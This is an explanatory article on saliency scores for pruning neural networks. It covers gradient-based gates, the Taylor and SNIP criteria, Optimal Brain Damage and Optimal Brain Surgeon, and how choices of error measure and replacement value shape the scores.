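# Saliency scores for pruning neural networks, and how redundancy hides importance

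## What is a saliency score meant to measure?

Pruning removes weights or larger parts from a neural network, usually by setting them to zero. People mostly do it after training, to get a smaller or faster network that makes nearly the same predictions. To choose what to remove, they use saliency scores, which estimate how much the network's error would grow without each part. These scores differ from image saliency maps, which mark the pixels in an input picture that most affect a classifier's output.

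### Networks, error and training

A neural network consists of simple elements called units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Image networks often use convolutional layers, in which a small set of weights (a filter) slides over the picture and produces a new picture, called a channel or feature map. A channel with all its connections counts as one unit.

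Most language models use a different design, the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a stream of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). Every layer reads from these streams and adds its output to them. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token's stream to another's. Layers of ordinary units, called MLP layers, sit between the attention layers. Weights, units, heads and whole layers are all components, meaning parts that one can remove as a single piece.

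The error, or loss, measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers, averaged over a set of examples. Its gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the error would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training computes the gradient on a small batch of examples, changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. The most common pruning schedule trains the network to completion, removes some components, then trains it again so that the remaining weights can compensate for the removed components. Many methods repeat the pruning and retraining several times.

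### Why people prune, and what they remove

Today, people prune networks mainly to reduce the memory and computation they need. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, which take up about 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 300 papers and concluded that pruning can make models 10 to 100 times smaller without significant loss of accuracy, though hardware could not yet deliver the matching gains in speed.

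Earlier work focused more on generalisation, meaning accuracy on examples outside the training set. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Pruning Algorithms*, trained a network with 671 weights on only 31 data points. A nearly straight line would have separated the two classes, but the network's boundary between them was contorted. A simple pruning algorithm then removed 659 of the weights, leaving 12, and the boundary became much smoother. Training such a small network from the start is difficult because nobody knows the right size in advance, and a network just large enough for its task can fail if its starting weights are unlucky. An oversized network learns quickly and depends less on its starting weights.

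Mozer and Smolensky also hoped pruning would make networks easier to understand. In *Skeletonization*, they wanted networks small enough to describe by a few rules, and thought a simple network that got 95% of cases right could be preferable to a complex one that got them all right. I doubt this carries over from tens of weights to billions, though Hoefler and colleagues left the question open.

Removing individual weights gives the most freedom in choosing what to delete, and it usually preserves accuracy best for a given number of deletions. But it leaves zeros scattered through the table of weights. To skip them, the computer must store the positions of the remaining weights, and ordinary hardware works fastest on tables without gaps. Evci (2018), in *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, noted that the ordinary calculation, zeros included, was usually faster until about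 90% of the weights were gone. Removing a whole unit instead deletes a complete row or column, leaving a smaller table that runs on the same hardware.

For language models, *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) sorts these larger removals into width pruning (rows and columns), head pruning and depth pruning. Depth pruning is especially simple in a transformer because a layer turns its input x into x + f(x), so deleting the layer passes x along unchanged. *Effective Model Pruning* (2025) describes N:M patterns, a compromise between removing single weights and removing whole units. These patterns fix how many weights may survive in each small group, for example two out of every four, and modern graphics processors can exploit them.

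### The ideal problem

The ideal way to remove k of a network's n components is to find the set of k whose removal raises the error least. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Le Cun, Denker and Solla stated this goal for weights and called it "practically insoluble in the general case".

Testing every set of units is impractical because there are too many. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 units out of 100, and a computer that tested a million sets per second would need about three million billion years to try them all. Real networks can have many more units. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) worked with VGG-16, an image network with 4,224 feature maps, in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. If the number of maps to remove is left open, there are 2⁴²²⁴ possible sets, a number with 1,272 digits.

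Exhaustive search works on very small networks. In *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, Feng, Tao and Wang (2024) built a digit recogniser with only 10 filters or units per layer, so there are just 252 ways to remove half of one layer. For larger networks, exhaustive search is still as impractical as it was in 1989. Ye and Zhang (2026), in *PruneShift*, say that pruning methods optimise a substitute because testing every candidate set takes too much computation.

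Pruning methods usually rank components instead. They score each one separately, sort the scores, and remove the k lowest. This would solve the ideal problem exactly if the damage from removing a set equaled the sum of the damages from removing each member alone. Swapping any of the k lowest components for one outside the set could then not reduce the total damage. The network of 100 units would then need 100 measurements instead of 10²⁹.

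Le Cun and colleagues openly assumed additivity as one of several simplifying approximations. The assumption is false in general, and the error is most damaging when one component can stand in for another. Ranking is also limited because the three components it selects always include the two it would select, while the best set of three need not include the best set of two. *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2024) therefore treats even the best possible ranking as an approximation that may not reproduce the best sets.

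Molchanov and colleagues pruned more cautiously, removing one feature map at a time, then retraining briefly and rescoring the rest before the next removal. Later scores therefore reflect earlier deletions, although they still scored each component on its own. This is iterative pruning, unlike one-shot pruning, which makes all its removals from a single ranking.

Ye and Zhang proved that a substitute needs more than high average agreement with the truth. For example, if a score orders 100 candidate sets correctly except for swapping the best two, its rank correlation with the truth is above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet the score picks the second-best set, and the correlation doesn't limit how much worse that set is than the best.

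### Measuring saliency directly

For a component i, the definition is

saliency of i = error without i − error with i.

This is a single-removal score because everything else stays in place. Mozer and Smolensky used the same difference for units and called it relevance, and Le Cun and colleagues used it for individual weights.

A positive value means that removal increases the error. Negative values are common. Evci removed the weights in the first layer of a small digit-recognising network one at a time and found that about 35% of the removals lowered the error, a share that stayed roughly constant throughout training. Molchanov and colleagues distinguished two ways to treat such weights. Ranking by the signed difference deletes them first, while ranking by the absolute difference treats any change in error as harmful and first deletes the components that affect the error least. In their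 experiments with estimated scores, the absolute difference gave better accuracy.

Direct measurement needs one pass through the data for each component. Le Cun and colleagues' digit recogniser had 2,578 adjustable parameters and about 9,300 training examples, so scoring every parameter once would have meant running the network about 24 million times, which they called "prohibitively laborious".

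Computers have become much faster since then, but the work still grows faster than the network does, because a network with more weights needs more passes and each pass takes longer. Reed and Marks put the work for one round of scoring at about M × W², where W is the number of weights and M is the number of examples, so doubling W quadruples the work. Rescoring after every deletion raises the work to about M × W³, and doubling W then multiplies it by eight.

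The direct method is often practical for large components. Molchanov and colleagues applied it to every feature map of VGG-16 on nearly 6,000 bird photographs, about 25 million runs in all, to get a reference for judging scores that need less computation. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so scoring each layer would take 96 passes through the data. Scoring each of its weights would take 175 billion passes, so those scores have to be estimated.

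### Choices inside the definition

The formula looks complete, but "error" and "without" both leave something open.

A component's saliency depends on the examples and the measure of error used to compute it. Le Cun and colleagues removed a layer from an earlier digit recogniser, which halved its number of parameters. The squared error rose tenfold on the training examples but only 50% on fresh test examples, and the number of misclassified test digits fell. The inputs used to compute a score are called the calibration data, and a component that matters only for inputs missing from that data will look useless.

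A saliency score also depends on whether error is measured against the correct labels or the full model's own outputs. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, used the full model's outputs. Under that choice, a component that causes a mistake counts as important because removing it changes the output, whereas measuring against the labels would count it as harmful. The better choice depends on whether the goal is to preserve the model's behaviour or its accuracy.

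A component's saliency also depends on what replaces it. Zero is the natural replacement for a single weight, since a connection with weight zero transmits nothing, but it is less natural for a unit. If a unit's output is always close to 5, it carries almost no information about the input, yet replacing it with zero shifts every total that depends on it, and the error may jump. Replacing it with its average changes almost nothing. Mozer and Smolensky remarked that a bias could replace a nearly constant unit, and Evci later built on this idea with a pruning method that multiplies the unit's average output by its outgoing weights, adds the results to the next layer's biases, and deletes the unit. The finished network is no larger than if the unit had been replaced with zero.

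The same issue arises in ablation, which is switching off a component of a trained network to see what changes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zeros in its main experiments but acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, and repeats the experiments with averages as a check. The problem is worse in a transformer because later components all read from the same stream, so zeroing even an irrelevant head can give them inputs unlike any in their training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well when zeros were used.

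Li and Janson measured the size of this effect by separating the loss of a component's information, which they called deletion, from the harm done by a misleading replacement value, which they called spoofing. Replacing the component's output with zero, its average, or its output on another random input erases the same information. So does replacing it with the constant that leaves the error lowest. Any damage beyond what that constant causes must therefore be spoofing.

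Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences where it had to name the person receiving an object. For the median head or MLP layer, replacing the output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero and 33.0% as much as replacing it with the average. Most of a typical zero-ablation score on this task therefore came from the replacement value. The ranking of components also depended on the replacement. They compared each method with a more careful one, which replaces the component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero, 0.825 for the average and 0.907 for the best constant.

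The last choice is when to measure the error. Saliency compares errors immediately after removal, but somebody who plans to retrain cares about the error after retraining. Hoefler and colleagues pointed out that using pruning scores implicitly assumes the first predicts the second. In one of their examples, an elaborate score did much better than simple weight size right after each cut, but only 0.4 percentage points better after retraining.

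Feng and colleagues tested the assumption by training 37,000 models. They correlated the error just after pruning with the accuracy after retraining. A correlation of −1 would mean that lower error always led to higher accuracy. On a toy digit recogniser with a fifth of one layer removed, the correlation ranged from −0.60 to −0.76. On three standard image networks it was 0.02, 0.01 and 0.19, which shows no useful relation. For VGG19, one of the three, 71% of the sampled sets gave higher accuracy after retraining than the set with the lowest initial error.

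This is strong evidence against taking the assumption for granted, but for the larger networks the sets were random samples, by default with half the filters in every layer removed, and many of those networks were probably badly damaged. A good pruning method would look for sets far better than a random draw, and Ye and Zhang's proof is a reason not to judge the best candidates by the average one. Feng and colleagues also found that even a fraction of the retraining markedly improved the correlation. They accept that the original definition still works where no retraining follows, as in some methods for large language models. There, scores based on the immediate change in error do beat weight size.

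## How can a single gradient estimate a unit's importance?

In 1988 Mozer and Smolensky showed that a single gradient calculation could estimate the saliency of every unit, without a separate pass through the data for each. The estimates can be ten times too small and still be highest for the unit that matters most. Many gradient-based scores in use today follow from the same derivation.

### The gate

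Large outgoing weights do not guarantee that a unit matters. Mozer and Smolensky pointed out that the effects of those weights may cancel, or that the receiving units may be saturated, meaning so close to their highest or lowest output that further input hardly changes them. To express what happens without a unit, they gave each unit an imaginary multiplier, or gate. Unit j then computes

oⱼ = f(Σᵢ wⱼᵢ αᵢ oᵢ),

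where oᵢ is the output of unit i, wⱼᵢ is the weight from i to j, αᵢ is the gate on unit i, and f is an S-shaped function that squashes any total into a fixed range. With a gate of 1 the unit works normally, and with a gate of 0 it has no influence. In this notation, relevance (their name for saliency) is

ρᵢ = E(αᵢ = 0) − E(αᵢ = 1),

where E is the error. A gate, unlike a removal, can change by a small amount, so the error has a slope with respect to it.

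If one plots the error against the gate, relevance is the difference in height between the two ends of the curve. Mozer and Smolensky took the slope at 1 and extended it as a straight line down to 0. The gate changes by −1 along the way, so the predicted change in error is minus the slope:

estimated ρᵢ = −∂E/∂αᵢ, evaluated at αᵢ = 1.

For example, if lowering the gate from 1 to 0.99 raises the error by 0.002, the estimated relevance is 0.002 / 0.01 = 0.2. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, gives this slope for every unit in one backward pass from the output. The gates stay at 1 throughout, so they don't have to be built into the network.

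The slope fluctuated strongly during training, so Mozer and Smolensky kept a running average, adding 0.8 times the old estimate to 0.2 times the newest measurement. A measurement loses about half its influence after three further updates and about 90% after ten.

To prune the network, they trained it until every output was within a set margin of its target, scored the units, removed the one with the lowest score, and repeated these steps. They chose the number of removals in advance, but suggested that a sharp rise in the lowest score might be a sign to stop.

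### Why squared error fails

Networks of the time usually trained on squared error, the sum of the squared differences between targets and outputs. This is a poor choice for scoring. The gate always appears multiplied by the unit's outgoing weights, so raising the gate by 1% has exactly the same effect as raising all those weights by 1%. It follows that, at a gate of 1,

∂E/∂αᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢ × ∂E/∂wⱼᵢ.

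Training pushes every gradient on the right towards zero, and at a minimum of the training error they are all exactly zero. The estimated relevance is then zero for every unit, including essential units.

Real networks rarely reach an exact minimum. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, trained many of their networks only until the outputs were within a tolerance, and the gradients never quite disappeared. But the remaining gradients are small and misleading. Under squared error, each example contributes in proportion to its remaining error, so the few examples the network has learned worst dominate the score.

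Mozer and Smolensky trained with squared error but scored units with absolute error, the sum of |target − output|. The slope of absolute error with respect to the output is 1 or −1 however small the remaining gap is, so well-learned examples influence the scores more than they would under squared error. Using two errors required a second backward pass because their gradients differ.

A one-unit example shows how much this helps. Suppose the output is tanh(2α), where tanh is a squashing function with limits of −1 and 1, and the target is 1. The output is 0.964 with the gate open (α = 1) and 0 with it closed (α = 0). Closing the gate raises the absolute error by 0.964, and the slope gives an estimate of 0.141, about a seventh of the actual increase. The squared error rises by 0.999, and the slope gives an estimate of 0.010, about a hundredth of the actual increase.

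Absolute error doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the squashing function is itself flat near its limits. If a longer-trained network computed tanh(3α), the true damage would rise to 0.995 while the estimate from absolute error would fall to 0.030.

### What the 1988 experiments found

The first test network had four inputs, one hidden unit (a unit between the inputs and the output) and one output. In its ten training patterns, input A always agreed with the correct output, so A alone was enough to solve the task. Inputs B, C and D had correlations of 0.6, 0.2 and 0 with that output. The trained weights still followed the correlations, at 3.15 for A, 1.23 for B, 0.83 for C and almost zero for D, so someone judging by weight size would have given B a substantial role.

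The directly measured relevance was 5.36 for A and close to zero for the other three inputs. The gradient estimate was 0.46 for A and between −0.03 and 0.01 for the others. The estimates therefore still ranked A first, but A's was only about a twelfth of its true relevance, probably because of the flattening described above. The estimates ranked the other three inputs in the wrong order, though the differences between them were tiny.

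The second task tested the choice of error measure. The output had to be on when A and B were both on (the rule) or when all four inputs were off (the exception). Networks with two hidden units learned to use one for the rule, which accounted for 15 of the 16 possible inputs, and the other for the exception, which accounted for one. Over 100 runs, the average importance estimate from absolute error was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. Squared error reversed the order, giving 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit. The networks always learned the exception last, so it had the largest remaining error and dominated the squared-error score.

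In the third task, a network learned to tell eastbound from westbound trains by seven features, six of which were partly correlated with the answer. Either of two pairs of features would have been enough: a long car and a triangular load, or an open car and white wheels. Trimming the inputs from seven to two left one of these pairs in all 100 runs. Random removal would do so 9.5% of the time, since two of the 21 possible pairs work. Other trimming procedures that Mozer and Smolensky tried succeeded in 50% to 90% of runs. This is the best evidence in *Skeletonization* for the full procedure, though retraining and rescoring after each removal may explain much of its success.

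They also compared trimmed networks with networks that were small from the start. In one task, two control inputs determined which of four other inputs the output should copy. Networks that started with four hidden units failed to learn it in 17% of runs and took a median of 52 passes through the training data. Networks trimmed from eight hidden units to four never failed and took a median of 45 passes. On random input-output pairs, networks that started with two hidden units failed in 17% of runs, compared with 8.3% for networks trimmed from six units to two. Trimming helped on nine of the ten training sets, but on the tenth the failure rate rose from 38% to 55%.

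These results support starting with a large network and trimming it, but they provide little evidence about the score because neither comparison included random removal. A bad choice of unit might have done almost as well, because Mozer and Smolensky noticed that removing a hidden unit often left the network good enough without any retraining. Reed and Marks report some separate support for the score from Segee and Carter, who found that a unit's relevance predicted well how much the error would rise after deleting its largest weight.

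### Activation times gradient, and weight times gradient

Later researchers put the same gate on other components and arrived at two simple formulas.

If a component's output is h, the gate turns it into αh, and the slope with respect to the gate is h × ∂E/∂h: activation times gradient. In 2016 Molchanov and colleagues reached this product through a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there. Keeping only the first derivative gives

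E(h = 0) ≈ E(h) − h × ∂E/∂h.

The Taylor criterion scores a unit using the product of its activation and the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation. For a feature map, it averages this product over all positions. Training already computes the activation on the forward pass and the gradient on the backward pass, so the score requires little extra computation.

*SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) puts a gate c on every individual weight, which Mozer and Smolensky had suggested was possible. The gate turns w into cw, so the slope with respect to c is w × ∂E/∂w, the weight times its gradient. The gradient alone is not enough because it measures the effect of changing every weight by the same amount, whereas removing a weight changes it by its full value.

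The two formulas are closely related. In *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) studied units whose activation function is linear on each side of zero. They proved that the sum of weight times gradient over such a unit's incoming weights, including its bias, equals the sum over its outgoing weights. Both sums equal the unit's activation times its gradient. They grouped Skeletonization, SNIP and the Taylor scores into one family on this basis.

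SNIP avoids the vanishing gradient by scoring the weights before training, when they are random and the error is far from a minimum. Lee and colleagues computed the scores on one batch of 100 or 128 examples, removed all the unwanted weights at once, and then trained the rest. A small digit recogniser with 99% of its weights removed had an error rate of 1.1%, against 0.9% for the full network. Removing 97% of the weights from an image classifier lowered its error rate from 8.26% to 8.00%.

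The gradient still has to be informative, which depends on the starting weights. Lee and colleagues removed 90% of the weights from a recurrent network that reads an image row by row. The error after training was below 2% when the starting weights were scaled to keep signals at a steady size from layer to layer, but about 47% with ordinary random weights.

### Taking absolute values before averaging

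In a trained network, averaging the slopes over examples before removing their signs can hide a unit's importance. Suppose that slightly closing a unit's gate raises the error on half the examples and lowers it equally on the other half, so that the slopes of the error with respect to the gate are −2 and 2. The average slope is zero, the same as for a unit that does nothing. Taking absolute values first gives an average of 2 for the working unit and zero for the idle one, and squaring first gives 4 and zero.

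Molchanov and colleagues therefore took the absolute value for each example before averaging. They noted that if the slopes follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, the average absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. So even when the slopes average to zero, the score still measures how widely a unit's effect varies between examples.

Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018), in *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning*, instead squared each example's slope and averaged the squares. In their derivation, this average estimates curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. They treated the average slope as zero, and found that including it made pruning worse. Their score and the Taylor criterion performed similarly when they pruned a network that predicts where people look in a picture.

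Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, averaged the slope over each batch, squared it, then averaged the squares over many batches. The slopes don't cancel completely, because a batch average still scatters around zero. If batches contain B independent examples, the average of the squares is σ²/B, and dividing every unit's score by the same B doesn't change the ranking. Scoring each example separately brought no improvement in most of their tests.

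SNIP averages the gradient over a single batch, then takes the absolute value. This works because the average is not yet close to zero before training.

Dropping the sign for each example also makes the score measure how much the network's answers depend on a unit, which is only weakly related to how much the unit helps. A unit that lowers the error by 2 on half the examples and raises it by 2 on the other half gets the same score as one that lowers it by 2 on all of them, even though removing the first unit would leave the average error unchanged.

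The estimates can still follow measured damage closely. Molchanov and colleagues found in 2019 that their score had a rank correlation above 0.93 with the measured effect of removing each channel in three large image networks. The correlation depended heavily on the position of the gate. In one layer of each block of a smaller network, it was 0.955 with the gate after batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel to a standard spread, and 0.275 with the gate before it. This is probably because the rescaling cancels any small change in a gate placed before it, so the slope is close to zero however important the channel is.

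### Comparing scores between layers

A ranking across the whole network also needs scores on a common scale. In the 2016 experiments on bird photographs, the Taylor criterion's rank correlation with measured damage averaged 0.73 within layers but fell to 0.14 when Molchanov and colleagues ranked all the layers together. Rescaling the scores within each layer raised the correlation across all layers to 0.73.

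Weight times gradient systematically gives lower scores to weights in larger layers. Tanaka and colleagues proved that in a simple network without bias terms, the signed scores add up to the same total in every layer. If one layer has 1,000,000 weights and another has 10,000, the average score in the larger layer is a hundredth of that in the smaller. Removing a large share of the network's weights in one step can then delete the whole larger layer and disconnect the input from the output. In Tanaka and colleagues' experiments, SNIP's absolute scores showed nearly the same pattern.

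Removing a few weights at a time helps because, as a layer shrinks, its remaining weights share the same total score, so their individual scores rise. Tanaka and colleagues proved that iterative pruning never deletes a whole layer prematurely if the scores are also all positive. They designed such a score, which uses no training data.

### The same scores in 2025 and 2026

Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *From Local to Global*, pruned language models by scoring each attention head or MLP channel as the sum, over its weights, of the absolute value of weight times gradient. When they removed half of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 without retraining, one-shot pruning gave a perplexity of 159 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text), and spreading the removals over 32 rounds of scoring lowered it to about 67. *Before Parc Fermé* (2026) uses the same product, through the LLM-Pruner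 method, to prune driving models while they are still learning by trial and error. The main obstacle at this scale is memory, because the calculation stores a gradient for every weight (*TriSP*, 2026).

*Fishers for Free?* (2025) saves computation by reusing the running average of squared gradients that Adam, a common training algorithm, already keeps for each weight. Multiplying this average by the squared weight gives an importance score. Pruning with this score worked slightly worse than pruning with freshly computed squared gradients, but much better than removing weights at random.

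Mozer and Smolensky's gate is still in use. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, put one on every attention head and MLP channel of a 10-billion-weight driving model that writes out its reasoning and then plans a path. They averaged the absolute slopes from 100 video clips. Scores based on reasoning errors and scores based on path errors agreed fairly well in the early layers but diverged in the later ones, so they removed only components that ranked low on both. After they removed 24% of the model's total weights, without retraining, it kept 94% of its score on questions about driving scenes. In the part that plans the path, a tenth of the MLP channels accounted for about 98% of the total score. Removing 93.75% of the channels there hardly changed the path errors, so in this case low scores were a good guide even when most of the channels were removed together.

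Researchers who study how language models work call the same estimate attribution patching. They estimate how much the output would change if they replaced a component's activation a with a′, its activation on a different input, by multiplying (a′ − a) by the gradient. Setting a′ to zero gives activation times gradient again, with a minus sign.

The flat slope is a problem here too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes the estimate as unreliable wherever the gradient is close to zero, and also uses a version that averages gradients at several points between a and a′. In the tanh(2α) example, averaging the slopes at gate values of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 gives an estimate of 0.965, against a true value of 0.964 and a single-slope estimate of 0.141. Averaging requires one gradient calculation per point.

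*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) tests a different remedy, which is to measure a few components directly and use the errors in their estimates to correct the other estimates. The paper warns that accurate estimates for single components may not accurately predict what happens when several change together.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to nonlinearity in the network downstream of the component. The full network's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own nonlinear function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based on the component alone increased the error. Adding the full network's second derivative in the direction of the change, recomputed over five small steps, cut the error by up to 82% on a language model with 8 billion weights.

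## What do second derivatives add?

Scores based on the average gradient are zero at a minimum of the training error. Deleting a weight there can still increase the error, because the error curves upwards as the weight moves away from its trained value. Le Cun and colleagues built a score from this curvature in 1989. In 1992, Hassibi and Stork extended it to account for changes in the other weights that compensate for the deleted weight.

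### Optimal Brain Damage

Suppose that each weight wᵢ changes by a small amount δwᵢ. The Taylor expansion gives the change in the error as

δE = Σᵢ gᵢ δwᵢ + ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢ δwᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼ δwᵢ δwⱼ + higher-order terms,

where gᵢ is the gradient for weight i. The second derivative hᵢᵢ is the rate at which that gradient changes as weight i itself changes, and hᵢⱼ is the rate at which it changes as weight j changes. The table of all these second derivatives is the Hessian, H. Its off-diagonal entries determine how the effects of changing two weights combine.

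The Hessian of Le Cun and colleagues' digit recogniser had more than six million entries, so they made three approximations. The "extremal" approximation assumes that training has converged, which makes the gradients zero and removes the first sum. The "diagonal" approximation assumes that the damage from deleting several weights is the sum of the separate damages, which removes the third. The "quadratic" approximation ignores the higher-order terms. Only the second sum remains. Deleting weight k changes it by −wₖ, so its estimated saliency is

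hₖₖ wₖ² / 2.

A weight therefore scores low if it is small or if the error is nearly flat along it. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 scores 0.5, while a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.5 scores 0.25, so Optimal Brain Damage would delete the larger weight first.

The diagonal second derivatives take about as much computation as the gradient. For a connection from unit j to unit i, hₖₖ is the squared output of unit j times the second derivative of the error with respect to unit i's total input. A backward pass computes those second derivatives layer by layer, much as backpropagation computes first derivatives. When several connections share one parameter, as in a convolutional layer, hₖₖ is the sum of their contributions.

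The backward pass also includes terms with the second derivative of the squashing function. Le Cun and colleagues noted that leaving these out guarantees that no estimate is negative. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (Laurent, Ballas and colleagues, 2020) says this simplified version is the one people use in practice.

The full procedure repeats the scoring and deletion, with retraining after each round.

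### The digit network

Le Cun and colleagues' network had about 100,000 connections but only 2,578 separate parameters, because many connections shared a value. Deleting parameters in order of their scores raised the training error much less than deleting them in order of size. Random deletion raised the error so much that its curve did not fit on the same graph.

Le Cun and colleagues also tested the scores' predictions by comparing the sum of the deleted parameters' scores with the actual rise in error. The two agreed well up to about 800 deletions, or roughly 30% of the parameters, after which the actual error rose faster than predicted. They gave two reasons for this. First, the off-diagonal terms become disproportionately important as deletions accumulate, since 800 deletions involve 800 diagonal terms but 319,600 pairs. Second, later deletions include larger parameters, for which the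 higher-order terms matter more.

That comparison did not include retraining. With retraining, deleting about 1,500 parameters, or 60% of the total, barely changed the error on either the training or the test examples. Retraining evidently repaired a lot of damage, including damage the scores had failed to predict.

### How well the approximations hold

Reed and Marks objected that a Taylor expansion is reliable only for small changes, and setting a weight to zero is often a large one. They compared scores with measured damage in a network that had to reproduce ten simple patterns through three hidden units. Low scores predicted the damage reasonably well at first. Once the network was partly pruned, some weights with low scores did much more damage than weights with higher ones, even after retraining and rescoring. They concluded that the problem was not too serious early in pruning, when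 a network has many spare weights.

Laurent and colleagues tested the assumptions on larger image networks, pruning without retraining between steps. When they made all the deletions in a single step with Optimal Brain Damage, the error diverged in all five runs. Spreading the deletions over as many as 140 steps and recomputing the scores at each one greatly reduced the damage.

Without retraining, the extremal approximation fails after the first step because the network is no longer at a minimum. Laurent and colleagues therefore restored the gradient term and scored each weight by the absolute value of −gₖwₖ + hₖₖwₖ²/2. This score generally preserved the training error better than Optimal Brain Damage, but the gradient term alone did about as well as both terms together.

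The Taylor expansion suggests why. If the error is quadratic and the network starts at a minimum, deleting weight i changes the gradient for weight j from zero to −hᵢⱼwᵢ. The gradient term for deleting j next is then hᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ, the cross term that the diagonal approximation leaves out. So recomputing the gradients after each small pruning step recovers some off-diagonal information without computing second derivatives. Retraining between steps would bring the gradients back towards zero and erase this information.

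Laurent and colleagues also found that preserving the training error better did not reliably lead to a better network after retraining. This fits the weak correlations that Feng and colleagues found between the two.

### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the whole Hessian and asked a different question: how much will the error rise if weight k goes to zero and all the other weights change in the best way to compensate? They still assumed zero gradients and a quadratic error. The task is then to minimise

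½ δwᵀ H δw, subject to δwₖ = −wₖ.

Here δw is the list of changes to all the weights, and δwᵀ H δw is shorthand for the sum of hᵢⱼ δwᵢ δwⱼ over every i and j. The standard way to minimise under a constraint is to add the constraint, times an unknown number λ, to the quantity being minimised. This gives the Lagrangian

L = ½ δwᵀ H δw + λ(δwₖ + wₖ).

At the best δw, the derivative of L with respect to every change is zero, so H δw = −λeₖ, where eₖ is a list with 1 in position k and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of the Hessian gives δw = −λH⁻¹eₖ. Entry k of this list is −λ[H⁻¹]ₖₖ, and the constraint says that it must equal −wₖ. Hence λ = wₖ / [H⁻¹]ₖₖ. Putting this value back gives two results:

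correction: δw = −(wₖ / [H⁻¹]ₖₖ) H⁻¹eₖ

saliency: wₖ² / (2 [H⁻¹]ₖₖ).

The first formula gives the change to make to every weight in the network, and the second gives the resulting rise in error. The method deletes the weight with the lowest score, applies the correction, computes a new inverse and repeats. It stops when the lowest score is no longer small compared with the error.

The Optimal Brain Surgeon score differs from the Optimal Brain Damage score only in replacing hₖₖ with 1/[H⁻¹]ₖₖ. The factor hₖₖ is the curvature along weight k with all other weights fixed, while 1/[H⁻¹]ₖₖ is the curvature when the other weights are free to adjust, and is never larger. Optimal Brain Surgeon therefore estimates the error after ideal retraining, provided the quadratic approximation holds.

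Both simpler methods are special cases. If the Hessian is diagonal, [H⁻¹]ₖₖ is 1/hₖₖ, so the score becomes hₖₖwₖ²/2 and the correction changes only the deleted weight, as in Optimal Brain Damage. If the diagonal entries also all equal c, the score is cwₖ²/2, which ranks the weights by absolute value. Magnitude pruning is therefore the right choice when the error curves equally along every weight and no two weights interact.

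### An example with four weights

Suppose that a trained network has four weights, and that the only off-diagonal entry in its Hessian is 0.9, between the first two.

| Weight | Value | Curvature hₖₖ | Optimal Brain Damage score | Optimal Brain Surgeon score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.095 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.1815 | 0.1815 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

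Magnitude pruning removes the fourth weight because it is the smallest, and the error rises by 4 × 0.5² / 2 = 0.5. Optimal Brain Damage removes the third weight, which is the largest, because the error is nearly flat in that direction. This raises the error by 0.1815.

Optimal Brain Surgeon removes one of the first two weights. Their diagonal entries in the inverse Hessian are both 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.26, so each weight scores 1/(2 × 5.26), or about 0.095. The correction raises the other weight in the pair from 1 to 1.9 and leaves the third and fourth weights unchanged.

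The low score depends on that correction. Deleting the first weight and leaving the second at 1 would raise the error by 0.5, nearly three times the increase from Optimal Brain Damage's choice. Each score also assumes that the other weight in the pair remains, so neither applies to removing both.

The example needs more than two weights, because with only two, both curvature methods always rank them in the same order. Inverting a two-by-two Hessian shows that the Optimal Brain Surgeon score of either weight is its Optimal Brain Damage score times the same factor, 1 − h₁₂²/(h₁₁h₂₂). Hassibi and Stork illustrated their method with a drawing of a two-weight network, in which both methods delete the same weight. With more weights, the factor can differ between weights. In the table, it is 0.19 for the coupled pair and 1 for the other two.

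### Computing the inverse

The obstacle is H⁻¹. For squared error, the Hessian is the sum of two parts. One comes from the first derivatives of the network's output, and the other multiplies the output's second derivatives by the remaining error on each example. Hassibi and Stork dropped the second part, which is small when the network fits its training data well. For a network with one output, that leaves

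H ≈ (1/P) Σ X Xᵀ,

where P is the number of training examples and X lists the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight on one example. Entry (i, j) of X Xᵀ is the product XᵢXⱼ, so hᵢⱼ is large when two weights tend to affect the output on the same examples and in a consistent way.

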